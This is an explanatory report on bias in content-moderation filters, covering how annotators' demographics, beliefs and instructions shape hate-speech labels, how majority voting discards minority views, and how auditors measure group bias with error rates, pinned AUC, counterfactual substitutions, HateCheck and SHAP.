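Much of the early evidence concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate how likely each tweet in two collections labelled by crowd workers was to be in this dialect. Raters had more often labelled tweets offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the other (0.35) when the tweets were more likely to be in the dialect. Classifiers trained on these labels were also more likely to flag such tweets.

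These correlations do not prove that raters misjudged the dialect, partly because the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweets, the second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The first group rated tweets in African American English as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. All three groups rated the same tweets, so the extra information changed the labels. Some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate.

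About 75% of those workers were White, and the experiment did not compare them with Black workers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. Black raters gave these an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White raters gave them 3.59. The gap is fairly small, at 0.30 standard deviations.

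Raters' beliefs made a bigger difference. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the five posts. The correlation was −0.51, which means the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in raters' average scores. For political conservatism, the correlation was −0.37. The first correlation is partly due to overlap between the scale and the posts, because the scale measures views such as denying racial inequality, and one of the posts downplays racism against Black people.

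Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how they rated posts in African American English, in this study or in a second one with 173 raters and 571 posts. In the second study, conservative raters found these posts more offensive than liberal raters did. Hiring more Black raters may therefore do little to reduce bias against the dialect, but telling raters about the dialect did change their labels.

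### Comparing groups and countries

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare how different groups rate a single item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. Another 173 people in the United States and India each rated part of a set of 990 conversations. In every conversation, the user had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer.

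*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings from the 252 people who passed quality checks. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is not typical. Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. The study had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender, so the second estimate is based on very few people.

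The largest international comparison is *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and asked each to rate 40 English-language comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average offensiveness rating was lowest in Oceania and the region that includes China (both 0.80) and highest in the Arab countries (1.19).

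With so many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Some of the individual variation was related to moral values, as people who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm gave slightly higher ratings.

The regional averages still matter to a developer that sends its labelling abroad. Raters in Africa, Latin America, India and the Arab countries called more comments offensive than raters in North America and Western Europe. A filter trained on their labels could therefore be somewhat stricter than American users would choose.

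### Why group differences are hard to find

Newer studies often find that raters' demographics explain little about how they label text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four collections of labelled text. In two of them, one on hate speech with 1,385 raters and one on offensive comments with 262, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the offensive comments. Maurer and colleagues think the results may differ because their analysis allowed for how strict each rater was overall. Without that step, a few very strict raters who happen to be older women can make it look as though age or gender matters.

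The researchers found that some groups reacted differently to particular kinds of text. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. But such findings may not carry over to new raters. When they randomly split the raters from the 21-country study into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Low agreement among raters does not by itself mean that demographic groups disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works with any number of raters. Alpha was similarly low for a large collection of toxic comments (0.27) and for DICES (0.24), but raters' demographics helped predict their labels in the toxic comments and were only weakly related to them in DICES.

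Raters can also broadly agree even when there is a large difference between groups. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels. Raters' demographics and all remaining error accounted for the other 8%. But the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. If a White rater had a 20% chance of doing so, a Black rater would have a 58% chance. However, raters in Africa had far lower odds than others. If many of the Black raters lived there, the two estimates would partly cancel out, and the overall difference between Black and White raters would be smaller than 5.5 suggests.

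Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why a group difference can be real and still hard to see. They treat each label as the sum of three parts:

label = average judgement of the text + shift linked to the rater's group + individual variation

In three collections, including DICES, no single rater characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

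Individual variation tends to cancel out when many labels are averaged. If its variance is σ² for one rater, it is σ²/*n* for the average of *n* independent raters, so averaging 100 raters reduces it to a hundredth. Averaging does not shrink the group shift in this way. A rater's group therefore helps little in predicting one label, but a filter trained on thousands of labels can still learn the shift.

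### Disagreement within one community

Members of the same group can also disagree widely. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use with affection or pride. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, one aimed at gay people, one at Black people and one at women. Twenty-one people from the targeted communities labelled the posts, with six to nine people for each slur.

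Agreement among raters, measured by alpha, averaged 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur against women, where 0.80 counts as high. Raters agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha on that question never exceeded 0.33. They also judged whether a moderation system should report each post, first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author did not. Their answers often changed between the two cases, which a filter that takes only the text as input cannot distinguish.

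Raters sometimes disagreed about what a post meant. One post used the slur against women to say that they badly wanted "a lemonade moment". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it nonsensical. The researchers interviewed seven of the raters and found that personal history also affected how people interpreted the slurs.

The researchers recruited through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so their raters probably had more in common than members of the wider communities do. But the raters had no training, which may have lowered agreement. The study included no outsiders, so it cannot show whether members of a community agree with one another more than outsiders do. It is good evidence, though, that one or two members cannot speak for everyone in the group.

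### How a majority vote removes a minority view

Many datasets keep only one label per text. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 48 that settled disagreements by simple majority and nine that discarded the disputed texts. More than half of the datasets included no information about raters' demographics, so nobody can check which groups were outvoted. Where researchers report demographics, the panel can be very narrow. All 16 raters for *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were men from the same country with some training in machine learning.

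Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of raters belong to a group whose members call a certain text harmful 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 30% of the time. A randomly chosen rater then calls it harmful with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. If a panel of five decides by majority vote, the text is labeled "harmful" only when at least three raters call it harmful.

| Panel (invented example) | Chance that the majority says "harmful" |
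|---|---|
| Five raters from outside the group | 16% |
| One from the group, four from outside | 30% |
| Five chosen at random | 32% |
| Three from the group, two from outside | 72% |
| Five from the group | 94% |
| Twenty-five chosen at random | 15% |

Guaranteeing the group one seat in five, its proportional share, does not help because a single rater rarely changes the result. Hiring more raters at random makes the group's position worse, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the overall population, most of whom do not find the text harmful.

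The text in the example is unusually divisive. Group membership accounts for about 17% of the variation in its labels, while Wang and colleagues found that no characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% across a whole collection. On most texts, a majority vote would therefore remove much less disagreement between groups. But texts like the lynching conversation exist, and a filter can learn to misclassify them if its developer keeps only the majority label.

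### Disagreement or error?

Some unusual labels reflect a rater's point of view, but others come from raters who misread the text, click at random or hurry. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters who labelled the 350 conversations, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Judging by their published counts, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Quality checks can therefore change the make-up of a panel, even when each exclusion is justified.

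Homan and colleagues list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. It can identify careless raters, but also sincere ones with a minority view. The researchers reduced the risk of excluding sincere raters by inspecting each suspicious rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

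Language is another source of error. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters in the 21-country study could say they did not understand a comment. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. All the comments were in English, so North Americans are unlikely to have understood fewer of them. They may have been more willing to admit confusion. If so, some labels from other regions were guesses, and some apparent cultural differences may be misunderstandings.

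How a project assigns texts to raters can also create false differences between groups. In the hate-speech collection, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to react differently to slang and misspelled words. By coincidence, the texts with the most unusual words had gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

Showing raters some of the same texts again later is a simple way to separate disagreement from error. A rater who gives the same unusual answer twice probably means it, while one who keeps changing answers may be careless or unsure. Asking for a short reason would also help, but both checks take time, and raters paid by the task would need extra pay for that time.

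### Instructions and working conditions

Small changes to a question can have a large effect on raters' answers. In their 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets offended them personally and whether the tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Workers who saw only the tweets gave those in African American English an average of 0.33 on the first question and 0.55 on the second. Information about dialect lowered the second average to 0.44, so asking about "anyone" instead of "you" made twice as much difference as giving workers that information.

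Davani and colleagues gave half their raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the rest use their own judgement. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among raters given the definition, but still significant. But a one-sentence definition is a weak intervention, and regular calibration sessions like OpenAI's might reduce the differences more.

There is much less evidence on the effects of pay, time pressure and fatigue. These studies compared people and instructions but did not randomly vary raters' wages, deadlines or hours. Aroyo and colleagues timed their raters, who took a median of two minutes per conversation, and treated many very fast answers as a sign of inattention. But raters who choose to rush may differ from those who rush to meet a quota. Maurer and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that labels can also depend on the order of the texts and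 raters' work setting.

Bad working conditions may plausibly lead to bad labels. The pace that Sama's raters described, for example, leaves little time for a difficult decision. A rater who has become numb to violent text may also judge it less severely. Researchers could test this by giving the same texts to raters with randomly assigned deadlines and shift lengths, then comparing their labels with those of people who had plenty of time.

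### Training a filter on disagreement

Developers can keep raters' disagreement in the training data instead of voting it away. The simplest method is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If two of five raters call a text harmful, a majority vote gives it the label 0, while the soft label is 0.4. Training then penalises the filter according to

loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

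where *q* is the soft label and *p* is the filter's predicted probability of harm. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the filter learns to predict how divided people are.

Davani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model learned to predict disagreement alongside the usual label. This improved its performance, even on tasks less subjective than judging offence, such as identifying parts of speech. But a soft label of 0.4 does not show who disagreed. The text could divide every group in the same way, or most members of a single group could find it harmful.

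Predicting each rater's labels separately preserves that information. One design uses a shared network to process the text and a separate output for each rater. Aroyo and colleagues report that this design improved hate-speech detection in earlier research. But it can't predict a new rater's labels until the model has been trained on some of them.

Jury learning goes further by letting a developer choose whose predicted judgements count. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), the model predicts a rater's label from the text, the rater's demographics and the rater's identity. The developer sets each group's share of the jury, and the system samples raters to match and combines their predicted labels. In the invented example, a jury with three members of the minority group would call the text harmful 72% of the time, if the predictions were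 accurate.

It is unclear how much of jury learning's improvement comes from demographic information. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that the original study compared jury learning with a model given only the text. It did not compare it with a model given the text and each rater's identity but no demographics. The improvement could therefore have come from learning individual raters' habits.

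Later results conflict. *Modeling Human Perspectives* describes a study in which adding raters' characteristics one at a time worked no better than leaving them out or shuffling raters into random groups. The 2026 paper used the same dataset but combined several characteristics, and found a substantial benefit. But a detailed combination may apply to only a few raters, so this model too may have partly learned individual raters' habits.

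Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the conflict. Telling language models about a rater's demographics did not make them better at predicting that rater's label. Balanced accuracy was about 59% either way, where 50% is chance. But the models got better at ranking texts by the average judgement of all raters. The correlation with the real ranking rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when the models were also told to reason about how a rater's background might matter. Part of this improvement may come from averaging more varied answers, which can give a finer ranking even if no single answer is more accurate. A model given only the text is likely to produce similar answers for every rater.

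Whichever of these methods a developer uses, it still has to decide what the filter should block. Even if it knows that 40% of people, or 80% of one group, find a text harmful, it has to choose a threshold for blocking.

### Whose judgement should count?

One answer is that the people a text attacks should judge it. They may recognise threats and insults that others miss, and they bear the consequences if the filter fails. Maurer and colleagues, for example, suggest having many women from different backgrounds label texts that contain slurs against women. Sap and colleagues (2021) urge developers to consult everyone a filter affects and to give more power to the targets of oppression.

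This approach has practical limits. A developer has to decide who belongs to a group and how many members to ask, and the reclaimed-slur study suggests that a handful is not enough. Some groups are also hard to recruit. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of posts aimed at minority groups, began with 13 groups and kept eight, partly because the recruitment platform had enough members of those eight. Developers may know least about the views of groups that are too small to recruit easily. Raters chosen this way also have to read attacks on their own group.

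A representative sample of the public has a different advantage, because a filter affects everyone who uses the product. If only the most easily offended people chose the labels, the filter might block speech that most users consider legitimate. But a representative sample includes people with racist beliefs, and the majority can outvote a minority on texts that attack that minority. For a global product, it is also unclear which public to sample. Davani and colleagues want filters to respect different cultures, but warn that a culture's dominant values can conflict with fair treatment of its minorities.

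The third option is to have raters apply a written policy and set aside their own opinions. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes this prescriptive approach from a descriptive one, which records the range of people's views. A single final label makes sense when raters apply a policy, but it discards the range of views that the descriptive approach is meant to record. Users can also read and challenge a written policy, which they cannot do with the private opinions of unknown raters.

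However, a policy moves the choice from the raters to the people who write it. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse in 4%. Whether the ordinary raters missed real dangers or the experts were too cautious depends on which standard one accepts. Detailed rules don't guarantee fairness either. Sap and colleagues note that some datasets with careful definitions still show bias against African American English.

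Much of this dispute comes from using one label for several questions. Experts are the right people to judge whether a text gives working instructions for a bomb. Muslims' views deserve particular weight on whether a joke demeans Muslims, and it is reasonable to ask a general chatbot's users whether a swear word belongs in it. A developer could write the policy with evidence from all these groups, then train raters to apply it. It could also keep each group's labels separate to see where the policy differs from what people think.

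Developers who replace human raters with language models still have to choose which models to use. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it compared gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of the texts in one collection, even when the models came from the same family. People disagree more than this, according to earlier research that the paper cites. But a developer that uses a single model for every label in effect relies on one rater, and may never see where another would have disagreed.

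## How is a filter tested for bias?

A bias test compares how a filter treats text about different groups. An auditor can run one without seeing inside the filter. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and used only the scores that came back. Datasets often do not record who wrote or read a text, as *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) points out, so most tests define a group by whom the text mentions. Such a test can show that a filter blocks harmless sentences about Muslims, but not that it blocks Muslim users.

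### Error rates for each group

The most direct test takes sentences that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the filter and counts the mistakes for each group, *g*:

FPR(*g*) = harmless sentences about *g* that the filter flags / all harmless sentences about *g*

FNR(*g*) = harmful sentences about *g* that the filter passes / all harmful sentences about *g*

These are the usual false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), calculated separately for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalised odds, which requires both rates to be the same for every group. If *A* is the group, *Y* is 1 for harmful text and *Ŷ* is 1 for text the filter flags, the standard for two groups, *a* and *b*, is

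P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

When *y* = 0, the equation compares false positive rates. When *y* = 1, it compares the shares of harmful text that the filter catches (1 − FNR).

Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor runs 1,000 harmless sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B through a filter. It flags 120 of the first and 80 of the second, so the false positive rates are 12% and 8%. Some of this 4-point gap may be due to chance in the choice of sentences. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ sentences, is

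margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here the margin is 2.6 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 6.6 points. With only 100 sentences per group and the same rates, the margin would be 8.3 points, and the auditor could not tell which group fares worse. Measuring the gap to within one point would take about 6,900 sentences per group. Real test sets can be much smaller. Hartmann and colleagues used one with 200 harmless sentences for Jewish people, which would give a margin of 5.9 points at these rates.

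The formula assumes that the sentences are independent. A thousand sentences made from 20 templates provide less information than a thousand written separately, because a filter that misclassifies one sentence from a template will probably misclassify most of the others. Auditors who make many comparisons also find some gaps by chance. With eight groups and five services, comparing each group with the rest takes 40 tests, and about two would look significant at the 95% level even if no service were biased.

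### One gap, several possible causes

A gap well outside the margin of error may still come from faulty labels. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 "harmless" sentences about group A are really hateful, and the filter correctly flags 45 of them. Of the 950 sentences that are really harmless, it flagged 75, or 7.9%, and the gap with group B disappears. Faulty labels can also hide bias. If raters wrongly label harmless sentences in a dialect as hateful, a filter that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

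Label errors on this scale are realistic. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the services' apparent mistakes, they judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful after all, depending on the service, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives were not hateful. They had tried to avoid this problem by using only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, but this removes disputed texts, which may be where a filter treats groups most unequally.

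A gap in false positive rates can also arise because people write different kinds of sentences about each group. Suppose a filter flags 4% of plain statements and 20% of sentences that quote an insult in order to condemn it, whichever group they mention. If half the harmless sentences about group A quote insults, but only a quarter of those about group B do, the false positive rates are again 12% and 8%. The gap still matters, because people who write about group A lose a larger share of their harmless text. To reduce it, the developer would need to improve how the filter handles quotations, and adjusting its response to the name of group A might achieve little. An auditor can check for this by comparing the groups on plain statements and on quotations separately.

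### When harmful text is rare

Test sets usually contain far more hate than real traffic does. Hartmann and colleagues used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, but only 0.17% of the random texts from OpenAI's services were hateful in 2022. The table shows how this difference affects the results of an invented filter that catches 90% of hateful text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text.

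| Per million texts | Balanced test set | Traffic with 0.17% hate |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 500,000 | 1,700 |
| Hateful texts blocked | 450,000 | 1,530 |
| Harmless texts | 500,000 | 998,300 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 5,000 | 9,983 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 99% | 13% |

The filter has the same error rates in both columns, but in real traffic about 87% of the texts it blocks are harmless. A small difference in false positive rates can therefore affect many people. If 0.17% of 100,000 texts about one group are hateful, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% blocks another 998 harmless texts. Lowering the share of hateful texts the filter catches from 90% to 80% lets through another 17.

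These counts don't show which error is worse, since one missed threat may do more damage than many wrongful blocks. Texts that name a frequently attacked group are also probably hateful more often than average. But when most blocks are mistakes, differences in the false positive rate largely determine whose harmless speech is blocked.

### Equal error rates or equal flag rates?

A simpler idea of fairness is that a filter should flag the same share of text about every group. This usually conflicts with equalised odds. If *p* is the share of a group's texts that are harmful, then

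flag rate = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR

Suppose 10% of texts about group A and 2% of texts about group B are hateful, and the filter catches 90% of hate and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text for both groups. The filter satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 13.5% of texts about A and 6.7% of texts about B. To make the flag rates equal, the developer would have to let through more hate against A or block more harmless text about B.

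*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that when groups have different shares of harmful text, a filter can have equal error rates and equal flag rates only if it flags harmful and harmless text at the same rate, which would make it useless. Hardt and colleagues note that a rule requiring equal flag rates would then forbid even a perfect classifier. The 5% quota that Apertus's developers set for each language is such a rule.

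Another standard asks that a block be equally likely to be correct for each group. This share is the filter's precision. In the example, 67% of blocks are correct for A but only 27% for B, even though the error rates are the same. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula that connects these quantities:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

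If two groups have different base rates (*p*) but the same precision, at least one of the error rates must also differ between them. Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct, which was possible because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended. A filter's developer could likewise choose whichever measure makes its product look fair.

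Equalised odds is usually the best of these standards for a filter, because it gives a harmless sentence the same chance of passing whichever group it mentions. Under the other two, that chance can depend on how often other people attack the group.

### Thresholds and pinned AUC

Error rates depend on the threshold, and different customers choose different ones, so many auditors also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the filter ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, and an AUC of 0.5 means it ranks them no better than chance.

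Pinned AUC adapts this measure to groups. The auditor mixes a sample of texts about the group with an equally large sample from the whole test set, then calculates the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC(*g*) = AUC[*s*(*D*₉) + *s*(*D*)], where |*s*(*D*₉)| = |*s*(*D*)|

Here *D* is the whole test set, *D*<sub>*g*</sub> is the part about group *g*, and *s* means a random sample. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), the group with the lowest pinned AUC suffers the most bias.

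Pinned AUC has a serious flaw, which its inventors, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, described in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). The score is a weighted average of four AUCs, which compare harmful and harmless texts within the group, within the general sample, and between the two in both directions. The weights depend on how many harmful and harmless texts each sample contains. The researchers tested Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, on a balanced set of artificial sentences, then deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the unchanged classifier appeared less biased. Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in 2025, but they balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, which avoids this distortion.

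A second paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), proposed replacing pinned AUC with three separate measures. In these measures, the "background" is the rest of the test set.

| Measure | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | From the group | From the group | The filter confuses harmful and harmless text about the group |
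| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | From the group | From the background | Over-blocking of the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | From the background | From the group | Under-blocking of attacks on the group |

Even these measures can miss a bias that appears only at some thresholds. Suppose every harmful text scores 0.9, harmless texts about group A score 0.6 and all other harmless texts score 0.1. All three AUCs are a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks every harmless text about group A, while a threshold of 0.7 blocks none of them.

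Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap. For harmless texts, the gap is ½ minus the probability that a random background text scores higher than a random text about the group. A gap of zero means that neither kind of text tends to score higher. In this example the gap is 0.5, the largest possible value.

A filter that ranks texts well can also look poor because of the threshold chosen. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had an AUC of 83% on a dataset of subtle, mostly machine-written hate, but it classified only 62% of the texts correctly at the threshold they used. An audit should therefore report error rates at a threshold that customers use, alongside any AUC.

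### Changing only the identity term

A counterfactual test avoids some of these problems by comparing a sentence with a copy of itself. The auditor changes only the identity term and sees how the score moves. Hartmann and colleagues summarised the results in a counterfactual token score:

score = average of [*f*(sentence with the dominant group's term) − *f*(same sentence with the marginalised group's term)]

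where *f* is the filter's score for hate. If "My neighbour is straight" scores 0.05 and "My neighbour is gay" scores 0.30, the difference is −0.25. A negative result therefore means that the filter finds the marginalised group's term more hateful.

Other researchers subtract in a different order, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing audits. Prabhakaran and colleagues subtracted the original sentence's score from the altered one's, so a positive result means the new term raised the score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses the absolute difference, which shows the size of the change but not its direction. Its baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, an absolute difference of 0.96.

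Averages can hide large effects. A term that raises the score by 0.3 in one sentence and lowers it by 0.3 in another has an average effect of zero. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) avoids this problem by recording each term's effect separately in 33 template sentences, written for the study and ranging from mild to highly toxic. The original sentence matters because a score already close to 1 has little room to rise. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that changing a name shifted the score less when the sentence was more toxic to begin with (a correlation of −0.48).

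A change in score affects users only if the score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 blocks a sentence, but a larger rise from 0.05 to 0.30 does not. Auditors should therefore count changed decisions as well as measure changes in score. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun with the name of a controversial public figure. They estimated that this could reverse the decision on roughly 10% to 40% of the comments flagged as toxic, depending on the threshold.

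Some substitutions change the meaning of a sentence, so the filter should change its score. Garg and colleagues give the example of changing "That's so gay", a common insult, to "That's so straight", which is not an insult. They expected fewer such cases among harmless comments, so they concentrated on harmless comments. Hartmann and colleagues likewise calculated separate scores for hateful and harmless sentences, and chose 34 pairs of neutral terms. Other substitutions produce odd sentences. Changing one word in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", which few people would write, so the filter's response to it is weak evidence of how the filter performs in real use.

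A filter can get a perfect counterfactual score of zero without working. For example, one that blocks everything treats every identity term alike. Garg and colleagues explain that if two terms appear in different kinds of sentence in the test data, a filter can classify every sentence correctly, and so satisfy equalised odds, but still fail when the auditor swaps the terms. Running both tests is therefore worthwhile, though neither will detect bias against a dialect if the test sentences are all in standard English.

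### Functional test suites

A functional test suite checks whether a filter correctly classifies particular kinds of sentence. The best known for hate speech is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Its designers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests. Eighteen contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a sentence condemning an insult that it quotes.

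Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Each group appears in 421 otherwise identical sentences, so differences in content cannot explain a gap between groups. An auditor needs to compare accuracy both by group and by test. In December 2020, Perspective was about 80% accurate for all seven groups, but it got only 4% of negated sentences like the one about Muslims right, so it would have blocked many people defending these groups.

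Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and others made from the same template. They also left out humour, because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but the suite does not test how a filter handles disputed cases. The sentences average only nine words and have no surrounding conversation, unlike much of what a chatbot writes. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that the filter lacks one particular weakness.

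Translation narrows the tests further. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A filter could pass this test and still block people for using slurs their own group has reclaimed.

Public tests also lose value once developers train on them. Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier wrongly learned to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, and that the training examples containing it came from HateCheck. A high HateCheck score for that classifier could therefore partly reflect memorization. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained its service on one of their datasets, because it did much better on that dataset than on the others. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing new sentences and keeping them private.

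### Finding the words behind a score

Once auditors have found an error, they may want to know which words caused it. SHAP is a method that estimates each word's contribution by hiding words in different combinations and recording how the score changes. It uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a team's winnings among its members. For word *i* in a sentence of *n* words, the contribution is

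φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other words, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are visible. In effect, the formula reveals the words one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when word *i* appears.

In an invented example, a filter scores the text "gay wedding" 0.05 when both words are hidden, 0.45 when only "gay" is visible, 0.10 when only "wedding" is visible and 0.60 when both are visible. Revealing "gay" first adds 0.40 and revealing it second adds 0.50, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.10 for "wedding", and the two contributions add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.60. An auditor could conclude that the filter is reacting mainly to the identity term.

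The number of word combinations doubles with every extra word, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million, so software usually tests only a sample. Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the services' mistakes but still needed over a million queries. Querying two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. Because they left out correct decisions, their results don't measure how often an identity term also contributed to a correct block.

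SHAP can also mislead because the filter may respond strangely to sentences with hidden words, which are unlike ordinary text. The software may also split words differently from the filter. The lists that Hartmann and colleagues published include fragments such as "ist" and "ple", which are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore read a sample of about 2,000 errors and sorted them by apparent cause. When two of them classified the same errors independently, their kappa was about 0.6, so even with SHAP the cause was often a matter of judgement.

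### What developers report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover both bias in the model and errors by the filter, and readers can easily confuse the two. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's own responses to prompts relating to "bias and integrity" are about as good as its predecessors' responses. For the filters around Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filters still block some harmless requests as a precaution. This overall comparison does not show whose requests the filters block by mistake.

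The company's August update on biology filters is more specific because it reports how much blocks fell for one subject. A similar figure for each identity group would be a first step toward measuring bias, although it would count correct blocks as well as wrongful ones.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. This finding is about the model rather than the filter. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks for Astra without the filter, so they cannot reveal bias in the filter either.

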